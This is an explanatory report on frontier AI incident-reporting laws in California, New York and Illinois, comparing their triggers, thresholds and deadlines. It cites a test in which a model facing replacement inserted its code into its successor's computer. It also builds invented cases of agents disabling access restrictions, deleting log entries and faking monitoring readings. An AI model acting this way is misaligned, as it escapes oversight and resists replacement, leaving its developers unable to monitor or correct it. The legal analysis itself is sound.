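# Incident-Reporting Deadlines and Scope in Frontier AI Bills

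## The bills, the laws and what an incident report is for

A frontier AI incident-reporting law requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to tell a government office when something goes seriously wrong with one of those models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists incident reporting, public transparency and written safety frameworks among the features they share. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted in a guide to the New York statute that there was not yet a federal standard for reporting these incidents. A fourth bill, California's SB 1047, never became law, but some of its wording appears in the others.

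An incident report under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a brief plain description, and whether it arose from internal use, meaning use of the model inside the company that built it. The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Larger developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An incident report, by contrast, is due only after an incident, so much depends on how the law defines an incident and when the reporting deadline starts to run.

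### What a government can do with a report

Most of the evidence of a failure in a frontier model is inside the company that trained it, in its logs, its training runs and what its staff noticed. Without a reporting rule, a government learns of the failure only when the company chooses to publish, an employee talks, or the damage is visible from outside. The California Legislature made a similar argument in the findings that open SB 53. It wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Prompt incident reports, it argued, would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening capabilities emerged. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of New York's law, has nearly the same passage, but with only "monitor effectively". Findings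 create no duties, so the difference probably has little legal effect.

The most urgent use of an incident report is to prompt a response. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Reports can also warn other developers, though this is slower and less direct. A trick that let one model evade its developer's monitoring may well work against a competitor's monitoring too. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that list doesn't include private companies. A warning to rival developers would therefore have to come through one of those public bodies or from a published summary.

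Any lessons from patterns across incidents would also appear in the published summaries. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary of them every year from 1 January 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Few companies train models of this size, and most reportable events are serious, so the first summaries may have few incidents to aggregate.

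In aviation, by comparison, US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain listed malfunctions, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. Investigators can then look for the same fault in other aircraft before it kills anyone. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois bill, also cited air travel, according to the Daily Herald, but as a precedent for safeguards in general. The AI laws differ considerably in how far they cover incidents that could have caused harm but didn't.

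### Four bills, August 2024 to July 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, came first. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Incident reporting was one paragraph of a much broader bill. Developers would also have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model.

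In June 2025, before California had enacted a replacement for the vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislators passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. Its reporting deadline and its rule for when the countdown begins match SB 1047's nearly word for word.

Wiener's second attempt in California was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which law firms tend to shorten to TFAIA. It drops the bans and outside audits of SB 1047 but keeps the incident report, with a longer deadline and a different definition of an incident. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and as of October 2026 it is the only one of the three enacted laws whose reporting duty is in force.

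Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose duties of this kind and the first to add a yearly independent audit. The best reading is that Illinois developers must report incidents from 1 January 2027, the same day as in New York. SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), delays the safety framework and the audit until 1 January 2028 but sets no separate start date for incident reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes two waves, with most provisions taking effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same date for the act as a whole, but adds that many of the substantive duties begin only in 2028.

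### Which RAISE Act?

Accounts of the RAISE Act often conflict because they describe different texts. The legislature passed one version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a counter-proposal closer to California's SB 53, but her proposal was a bargaining document and did not itself become law. New York developers will have to follow a third text, which came out of the negotiation.

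The two signing dates add to the confusion. New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second one with agreed changes, called a chapter amendment. Davis Polk explains that Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025 on that condition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment repeals the whole article that the first bill added and replaces it with a new one.

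A commentator's vocabulary is the quickest way to tell which version of the text they used. In the June version, a "large developer" reports a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and the maximum penalties are $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also forbids developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the final version, a "frontier developer" reports a "critical safety incident" to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, and the ban on risky deployment is gone. Both versions set a 72-hour deadline, so a mention of it doesn't show which one the commentator used.

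The June text was to apply from the ninetieth day after it became law. By a plain count, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 1 January 2027. The old text may have applied in the days between.

### Who has to report

All of these texts start from the same threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, which counts the simple arithmetic done in training a model. SB 1047's rules for data centers give a sense of the scale. They applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

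The bills added different conditions to that number. Under SB 1047, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning they trained the finished model further on new data. New York's June text kept the $100 million test but applied it to both the model and the developer's total spending on training frontier models. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, if the computing for the small model cost more than $5 million.

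SB 53 has no cost test. A frontier model is simply a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications along with the original run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to, so a company partway through its first big training run is already covered. Money enters at a second tier. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's final text and the Illinois act use the same two tiers and the same figures. (The Wiley Rein alert lists the computing threshold among the things the New York amendment added. The June text already had it; the revenue line was the new part.)

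Computing tends to get cheaper, so a training run of a fixed size can fall below a $100 million cost threshold and no longer be covered, even if the statute doesn't change. A revenue test depends instead on how much the company earns. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $90 million on a training run of just over 10^26 operations. New York's June text would not have applied to it. Under the final text, it would have to report critical safety incidents like every other covered developer, but would not have to write a safety framework.

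All three enacted laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. Davis Polk blurs this distinction in one passage, which says the New York law requires "large developers" to report, although its introduction correctly gives the duty to all frontier developers. The biggest laboratories easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, and so does a small laboratory controlled by a large company, because affiliates' revenue counts. An independent developer with a lot of investment but little revenue would have to report incidents but would not be fined for failing to do so.

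Both bills include a way to revisit their thresholds. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature, but requires California's Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the legislature recommendations.

The table below gives the two enacted texts of the RAISE Act separate rows.

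| Bill | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | AI safety incident: one of four kinds of event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident: three kinds involving actual harm, and one involving a model's deception of its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or limb | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
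| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; since replaced | Safety incident: critical harm, or one of four kinds of event giving evidence of an increased risk of it | 72 hours | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, final text (New York) | Signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, as in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in SB 53 |
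| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026; reporting duty from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, as in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, as in SB 53 |

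## Which events must be reported

SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 text relied mainly on a risk-based trigger, under which an event could be reportable because it raised the danger of a catastrophe, even if it had hurt nobody. SB 53 relies mainly on a harm-based trigger. A developer has to report most events only if they have caused death, injury or enormous damage, but it has to report a model that deceives it even without such harm.

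### SB 1047 and the risk of critical harm

SB 1047, or the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four routes:

- A model autonomously does something that no user requested.
- The model's weights leave the developer's control or fall into the wrong hands, through theft, misuse, accidental release, unauthorized access or "escape".
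- Technical or administrative controls fail critically, including controls on who can modify the model.
- Somebody uses the model without authorization to cause a critical harm or materially enable one.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's filters and monitoring.

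An event on this list was reportable only if it increased the risk of critical harm, so the definition of critical harm largely determined what had to be reported. For example, a model that books the wrong flight has arguably done something no user requested, but it hasn't increased that risk. The definition covered mass casualties, a term the bill did not quantify, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same amount of harm counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence for a human. A catch-all added other grave harms of comparable severity.

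The definition excluded harm from publicly available information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what the software could do.

The sentence joining the list to the risk test was ambiguous because it referred to the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of" the four routes. This could mean that the incident itself had to be a theft, a failure of controls or another event on the list. It could also mean that the list described how the feared harm would come about, and that the incident could be anything that made that harm more likely. Suppose an intruder spends a week inside a developer's network and maps the servers that hold the weights, but copies nothing and never reaches the weights. Under the narrower reading, this is probably not an incident,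 because nobody has accessed the weights. Under the broader reading, it might be, since a harmful theft is now more likely. The narrower reading is more natural for a definition of an incident, and New York's drafters removed the doubt by stating it explicitly.

### New York's first definition

The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025) adopted SB 1047's four kinds of reportable event with small changes. To count as a "safety incident", an event had to be one of the listed kinds and give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York also made any known case of critical harm reportable, even if it matched nothing on the list.

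The change from increasing a risk to giving evidence of one matters for incidents that a developer catches early. Suppose engineers find that a model has been disabling a safety check for months, and they fix the fault the same day. Their discovery has, if anything, made a catastrophe less likely, but it is good evidence that the model was more dangerous than anyone had thought. A developer could dispute whether SB 1047 covered such an event, while New York's June text covered it more clearly.

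New York also widened the item on unauthorized use. SB 1047 covered unauthorized use that would cause or enable critical harm, whereas the June text listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and relied on the risk test to exclude trivial cases.

New York's definition of critical harm was narrower than California's, though. It required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, and it had no catch-all for comparable harms. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that a person directed with a model's advice fell outside both categories. If a person's own actions came between the model and the harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in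 it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and other designs, security measures or protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm.

### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

The codified text of SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The text doesn't name them, so the labels below are for convenience.

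| Clause | What happened | What makes it reportable | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Somebody accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury results | Harm |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Harm |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Harm |
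| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior | The manner of it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Risk |

The weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control clauses all require harm that has already happened, so only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed.

The amount of harm required differs between the clauses. A single bodily injury is enough for the weights and loss-of-control clauses. The catastrophe clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. That incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of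 its developer or user; or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Some deadly attacks may not have to be reported. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's expert advice, builds a chemical weapon and kills 40 people with it, injuring nobody else. Only the catastrophe clause could apply, because nobody has stolen the weights, the developer still controls the model, and the model has deceived no one. But 40 deaths are below that clause's threshold. A regulator could reply that the risk was of a much larger toll and that part of it materialized. The developer seems to have the better argument on the wording, so this attack would be harder to bring within the law than a loss of control that breaks one person's arm.

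SB 53's definition, like SB 1047's, excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is SB 53's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Information in a specialist journal might qualify more easily under SB 53, because SB 1047's exclusion depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

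The deception clause applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, so a chatbot that lies to a customer isn't covered. The deception must aim to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but it doesn't have to succeed. The developer must also conclude that the manner of the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definitions don't specify how large an increase is material or what level of risk to compare it with.

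The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately set up situations in which a model might deceive them, and without it every successful test could become an incident. The Assembly committee that examined SB 53 described one experiment in which a model facing replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. A test designed to bring out that behavior would be excluded. But the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model tampers with the monitoring during a test of its chemistry skills, the deception could still count as an incident, because the test wasn't designed to elicit it.

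SB 53's reporting section also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models too small to qualify as frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It does not extend this encouragement to other kinds of events, such as near misses on frontier models.

### How the definition narrowed in the summer of 2025

The harm requirement for stolen weights was added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. The committee analyzed the bill again in September, after the 5 September amendments finalized the definition. The table compares the two versions.

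| Part of the definition | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or copying out | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No risk test | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
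| Cyberattacks that can lead to one | Attacks that a model conducts or assists | Attacks that a model makes with no meaningful human oversight |
| Events that add up to one | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Models covered | Foundation models | Frontier models |

Most of these changes removed events from the definition. The lower casualty threshold added some, since a risk of 60 deaths was not catastrophic under the July text but is under the September text. However, the lower threshold does not restore events that the other changes exclude. If a criminal group used a model's help to shut down a city's hospitals, the attack might have met the July definition if enough patients died. Under the September definition, it counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, or if another part of the definition applies.

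Under the July version of the weights and deception clauses, a developer had to report an event if it established that an outsider had copied the weights or that the model had deceived it to get around its monitoring. The developer did not have to show harm or assess the risk. The legislature had in effect already judged such events dangerous enough to report.

In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee listed limiting certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm" among the changes made to address opposition concerns. It described the reporting system's aim as finding and reducing potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The final definition serves that aim poorly, because most of it applies only after people have been hurt.

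The committee illustrated the faster notice for emergencies with a developer that detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon and alerts law enforcement. But SB 53 requires that notice only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If nobody has released the weapon, no harm has resulted and no clause of the definition obviously applies. A developer would surely call the police anyway, but the plain wording of SB 53 would not require it to.

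SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code, contain a second definition of a critical safety incident. Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, still counts unauthorized access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and it refers to foundation models rather than frontier models. Neither feature remains in the reporting section. The drafters most likely trimmed one definition and missed the other, although nothing in the committee's analysis confirms this.

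The mismatch has a modest practical effect. Section 1107 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer whose job is to stop thieves from using stolen weights for fraud therefore has a somewhat stronger claim to protection. The company still does not have to report a theft that leads only to financial loss, unless the loss is large enough and of the right kind to meet the catastrophe clause.

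### New York and Illinois adopt California's definition

New York dropped its June definition during negotiations over Governor Hochul's signature. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several important provisions from the original bill.

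The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final text, combines incident-reporting rules from SB 53 and SB 1047. It takes its definition of a critical safety incident nearly word for word from SB 53, along with the definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the exclusions. The 72-hour deadline and the rule for starting the clock still come from SB 1047. New York developers will therefore have much less time than California developers to report the same small set of events. The final text drops SB 1047's four routes by which an event could qualify as an incident, and the test of increased risk that applied to all of them.

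The negotiations also raised the question of whose model an incident concerns. SB 1047's reporting duty covered a model and any derivatives the developer controlled. The enacted laws cover incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, which is less clear when an outside company has downloaded and altered a model. Under Hochul's memorandum, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This implies that such incidents can be reportable. The reporting section of the final text has no equivalent sentence, so a developer that releases its weights publicly has little guidance on how far its duty extends to altered copies.

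Illinois borrowed its definition from SB 53. The engrossed version of SB 315, the text as one chamber passed it, contains all four of SB 53's clauses. The enacted version, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps the requirement that unauthorized access to weights result in death or bodily injury, as well as the same exclusions from catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise says the act's definitions closely follow those of California and New York.

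### The definitions applied to three invented events

#### An intruder copies the weights

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the complete weights of a frontier model. The developer finds the theft two weeks later. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign yet of what the intruder has done with the copy.

SB 1047 and New York's June text both listed theft of weights, so whether a theft had to be reported would have depended on whether it increased the risk of harm. It almost certainly would have if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help with a biological weapon when its safeguards were off, because a thief can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. The increase in risk would have been less certain for a model with no worrying abilities, though models above the computing threshold were presumably the most likely to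 have such abilities.

Under SB 53's July draft, the theft alone was reportable. Under the three enacted laws, the theft is not reportable, because it has caused no death or injury. If the thief later uses the model to hurt someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The developer then has to learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy, which would be running on computers the developer can't monitor.

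#### A model hides its actions from monitoring

Suppose a developer offers customers a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks over many steps. During an ordinary job, the agent turns off a restriction on its internet access, finishes the work, and deletes the log entries that recorded the change. The agent does no damage, but an engineer notices the missing entries a few days later.

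The July draft of SB 53 covered this too. The model deceived its developer to defeat its monitoring, and nobody was running an evaluation.

Under the enacted laws, reporting also depends on whether the manner of the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. One engineer might argue that the agent was only trying to download a software package, which poses little risk of mass death. Another might answer that a model able to remove evidence from its own logs could do so for more harmful purposes, and that the company no longer knows what else is missing. Both positions seem reasonable. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent had used its hour online to copy passwords, and weaker if it had only hidden a failed software test.

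It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have required a report. The agent acted without any user's request and a control failed, but the episode may have only revealed an existing risk of critical harm rather than increased it. New York's June text would have made reporting more likely because it refers to evidence.

If a customer had told the agent to delete the logs, its behavior would not have been "other than at the request of a user", so one of the grounds for reporting it under SB 1047 and the June text would not have applied. SB 53's deception clause has no such condition, though a developer might argue that the customer, rather than the model, was then responsible for the deception.

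#### A chemical attack fails

In the last case, a man with an ordinary paid account gets a model to help him plan a chemical weapon attack, in breach of the model's terms of use. He builds the device and takes it to a train station, where it fails. The police arrest him and find the conversations on his laptop.

The enacted laws do not require developers to report a failed attack of this kind, because the weights are safe, the model has deceived nobody, and no harm has resulted. The July draft of SB 53 did not cover it either, so the September amendments did not cause the omission.

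SB 1047 and the June text might have covered the attack through their items on unauthorized use. Neither defined "unauthorized", but a use that breaks the developer's terms could plausibly count. Much would have depended on what instructions the model had given the attacker. If an ordinary person could have found the same instructions in public sources, SB 1047 would have excluded the resulting harm. The June text had no such exclusion, but it required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in any harm that an intervening person caused. Under both texts, the developer would also have had to decide whether an attack that was already over indicated any future risk.

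The answers would change if the man had attacked a power grid's computers instead. SB 1047 expressly included cyberattacks for which a model gives precise instructions. The June text did not cover attacks directed by a person. Under the enacted laws, even a successful attack on the grid would probably fall outside the definition if he ran it himself, because a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

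The results for the original version of each event are below, with the doubtful cells marked.

| Definition | Weights copied, nobody hurt | Model hides actions from monitoring | Chemical attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably reportable | **Doubtful:** did the event increase the risk, or reveal it? | **Doubtful:** was the advice already public, and does a past attack increase future risk? |
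| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Probably reportable | **Doubtful,** leaning toward reportable | **Doubtful:** was the model a substantial factor, and is the failure evidence of increased risk? |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| SB 53 as enacted | Not reportable | **Doubtful:** is the increase in catastrophic risk material? | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act, final text | Not reportable | **Doubtful,** as in SB 53 | Not reportable |
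| SB 315 (Illinois) | Not reportable | **Doubtful,** as in SB 53 | Not reportable |

### Weighing the two triggers

The case for a risk-based trigger is that it catches near misses. All three invented events are warnings that a government could still act on. It could help trace the stolen weights, ask other developers whether their agents delete logs, or find out whether the man in the train station had accomplices. A report made after a death or injury helps explain what went wrong but comes too late for the first victims.

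Its weakness is that the developer judges the risk. A company that would prefer not to report can conclude that the increase in risk was not material, and may sincerely believe it, because the evidence is thin and the staff assessing how badly the safeguards failed are often the ones who built them. A prosecutor who disagreed would have to prove a change in the probability of an event that has never happened. For honest developers who can't tell what counts as material, the safe course is to report everything, and an agency with a small staff may then overlook an important report.

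A harm-based trigger avoids most of this uncertainty, since a company can usually tell whether somebody is dead or injured. It also produces few reports, which suits companies worried about the burden. But SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control," and its weights clause requires the injury to result from the unauthorized access. Months may pass between a theft and an attack, and several people may handle the copy in that time. For stolen weights, the harm-based trigger therefore delays the report and still leaves it hard to tell whether one is required.

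The weights clause in SB 53's July draft avoided both problems. It applied whenever someone accessed, altered or copied the weights without permission, and required no forecast or injury. The list of malfunctions in the aviation rules works similarly. Such lists catch some trivial events, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, which may technically be unauthorized access. Legislators could have limited the clause to copies that leave the company, or to some minimum share of the weights. Instead, they required death or bodily injury, which excludes the theft of an entire frontier model as well as the employee's mistake.

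The deception clause is harder to fix in this way. Models can mislead their developers about matters as small as a skipped test, and a duty to report every instance might make the serious ones harder to find, so the law probably needs some filter for severity. But it could have used a narrower filter than catastrophic risk. It could have listed the acts that matter, such as disabling a safeguard, altering a log or copying weights, and required a report whenever a model concealed one of them from its developer. The developer would then have had to find out what the model did, which its engineers need to know anyway, before anyone estimated the chance of a catastrophe.

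## How fast a report is due, and what starts the clock

The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the due date also depends on when the clock starts. A developer can take weeks to work out what a model did and why, so a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer is certain can fall later than a 15-day deadline that starts when it first has good evidence.

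### The starting point in each text

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Under the reasonable-belief test, the 72 hours could start before anyone at the developer had concluded that there was an incident. For example, if an engineer had logs that would convince most of her colleagues that a model had copied itself to an outside server, the 72 hours would already be running, even if her manager had called it a bug and postponed discussing it.

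SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", in the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces. The act doesn't define "discovering". A developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until it knows that the event meets the legal definition. On that reading, the 15 days for an incident under the deception clause wouldn't start until the developer had finished assessing the catastrophic risk. The state could answer that a developer discovers an incident when it learns what happened, and that the 15 days are for working out the legal category. SB 53 also lets developers amend a report when they find out more, so the legislature evidently didn't expect them to complete an investigation before reporting.

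The state's reading seems better, but even that reading requires the developer to know what happened. A rule can start the clock earlier. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, the rule on medical record breaches treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. SB 53 has neither this language nor the reasonable-belief test that the same senator had put in SB 1047 a year earlier. A developer could plausibly cite both omissions as evidence that California's deadline starts only with actual knowledge.

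Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the clock starts only when they learn enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. The act does not mention confirmation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same reading. Omitting confirmation makes little difference, because a developer will almost always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it is certain.

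None of these texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. One engineer may know that a model altered its logs, while another knows that it had access to a laboratory's ordering system. Together, these facts might support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but it is unclear whether the company has "learned" them before the engineers talk.

### Determination or reasonable belief in New York

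Published accounts of the New York law differ on when the 72-hour reporting period begins. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, published four days after the governor signed the first bill, it begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the legislature's original version as requiring disclosure within 72 hours of an incident, which would start the clock before the developer knew about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, comparing the same version with SB 53, wrote that the period begins when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

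The chapter amendment, S8828 (A9449 in the Assembly), sets two starting points for the clock. Under the 8 January print (New York State Senate, 2026), a frontier developer must report within 72 hours "from a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also quotes the phrase about a determination, which covers only the first starting point.

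The earlier deadline should control, though a developer might argue that the word "or" lets it use whichever deadline falls later. If a developer has good evidence of an incident on a Monday but confirms it three weeks later, its reasonable-belief deadline passes on Thursday. It has not yet made a determination, so it has no other deadline to rely on and is already in breach if it hasn't reported. It would be strange if a determination weeks later could undo that breach. The reference to a determination then matters only in unusual cases, such as when an executive declares an incident before the evidence supports one.

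The final text introduced the word "determination". The June version, like SB 1047, referred to learning of the incident. The change may have come from the Department of Financial Services, which will house the office that receives the reports. The department's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, as first issued in 2017, required notice of certain events within 72 hours "from a determination" that one had occurred. That regulation had no separate reasonable-belief test, so the AI law is stricter on this point.

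The law almost certainly uses the January wording. New York adds a letter to a bill's number when its text is amended, as in S6953-B, the Senate number of the June version. LegiPlex (2026), a bill-tracking service, lists the amendment that became law on 27 March as S8828, with no letter.

### One incident, day by day

Imagine a developer that uses one of its own frontier models for internal research:

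- On day 0, an alarm shows that the readings from a monitoring system have not changed for an hour.
- On day 2, engineers find commands, apparently from the model, that replaced the live readings with a recording while the model ran jobs that nobody had approved.
- On day 20, having ruled out an intruder and a software fault, they confirm that the model did it and conclude that the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

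To isolate the deadlines, we assume that the event is reportable under every text and that the evidence on day 2 is enough for a reasonable belief. We also assume that everything happens at noon, so a 72-hour deadline falls exactly three days later.

| Rule | Starting point | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, both RAISE Act texts, SB 315 | Reasonable belief | Day 2 | Day 5 |
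| SB 53, if strong evidence counts as discovery | Strong evidence | Day 2 | Day 17 |
| SB 53, if discovery requires confirmation | Confirmation | Day 20 | Day 35 |
| An imaginary 72-hour rule that starts only at a determination | Confirmation | Day 20 | Day 23 |

If only a determination could start New York's clock, its rule would be the one in the last row. The report would then be due on day 23, six days later than under the stricter reading of SB 53, even though New York's 72-hour deadline is a fifth as long as SB 53's 15 days.

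Extending the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days delays the due date by 12 days. Starting the clock at confirmation instead of at strong evidence delays it by however long the investigation takes, which here is 18 days. The starting point therefore matters more than the length of the deadline only when the investigation lasts more than 12 days. If the engineers had confirmed the cause on day 4, a 72-hour report would be due on day 5 or day 7, depending on the starting point, and a 15-day report on day 17 or day 19.

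A deadline that depends on confirmation also gives the developer some control over when it must report. It could delay confirmation by putting two people on the investigation instead of ten, or by asking for one more round of tests. A reasonable-belief rule removes most of that control, but its starting point is easier to dispute. The engineers might say that a software fault seemed just as likely on day 2, and that they had grounds for a reasonable belief only on day 9, when they ruled the fault out. Their report would then be due on day 12. A prosecutor who thought it was due on day 5 would have to reconstruct what the engineers knew during that week.

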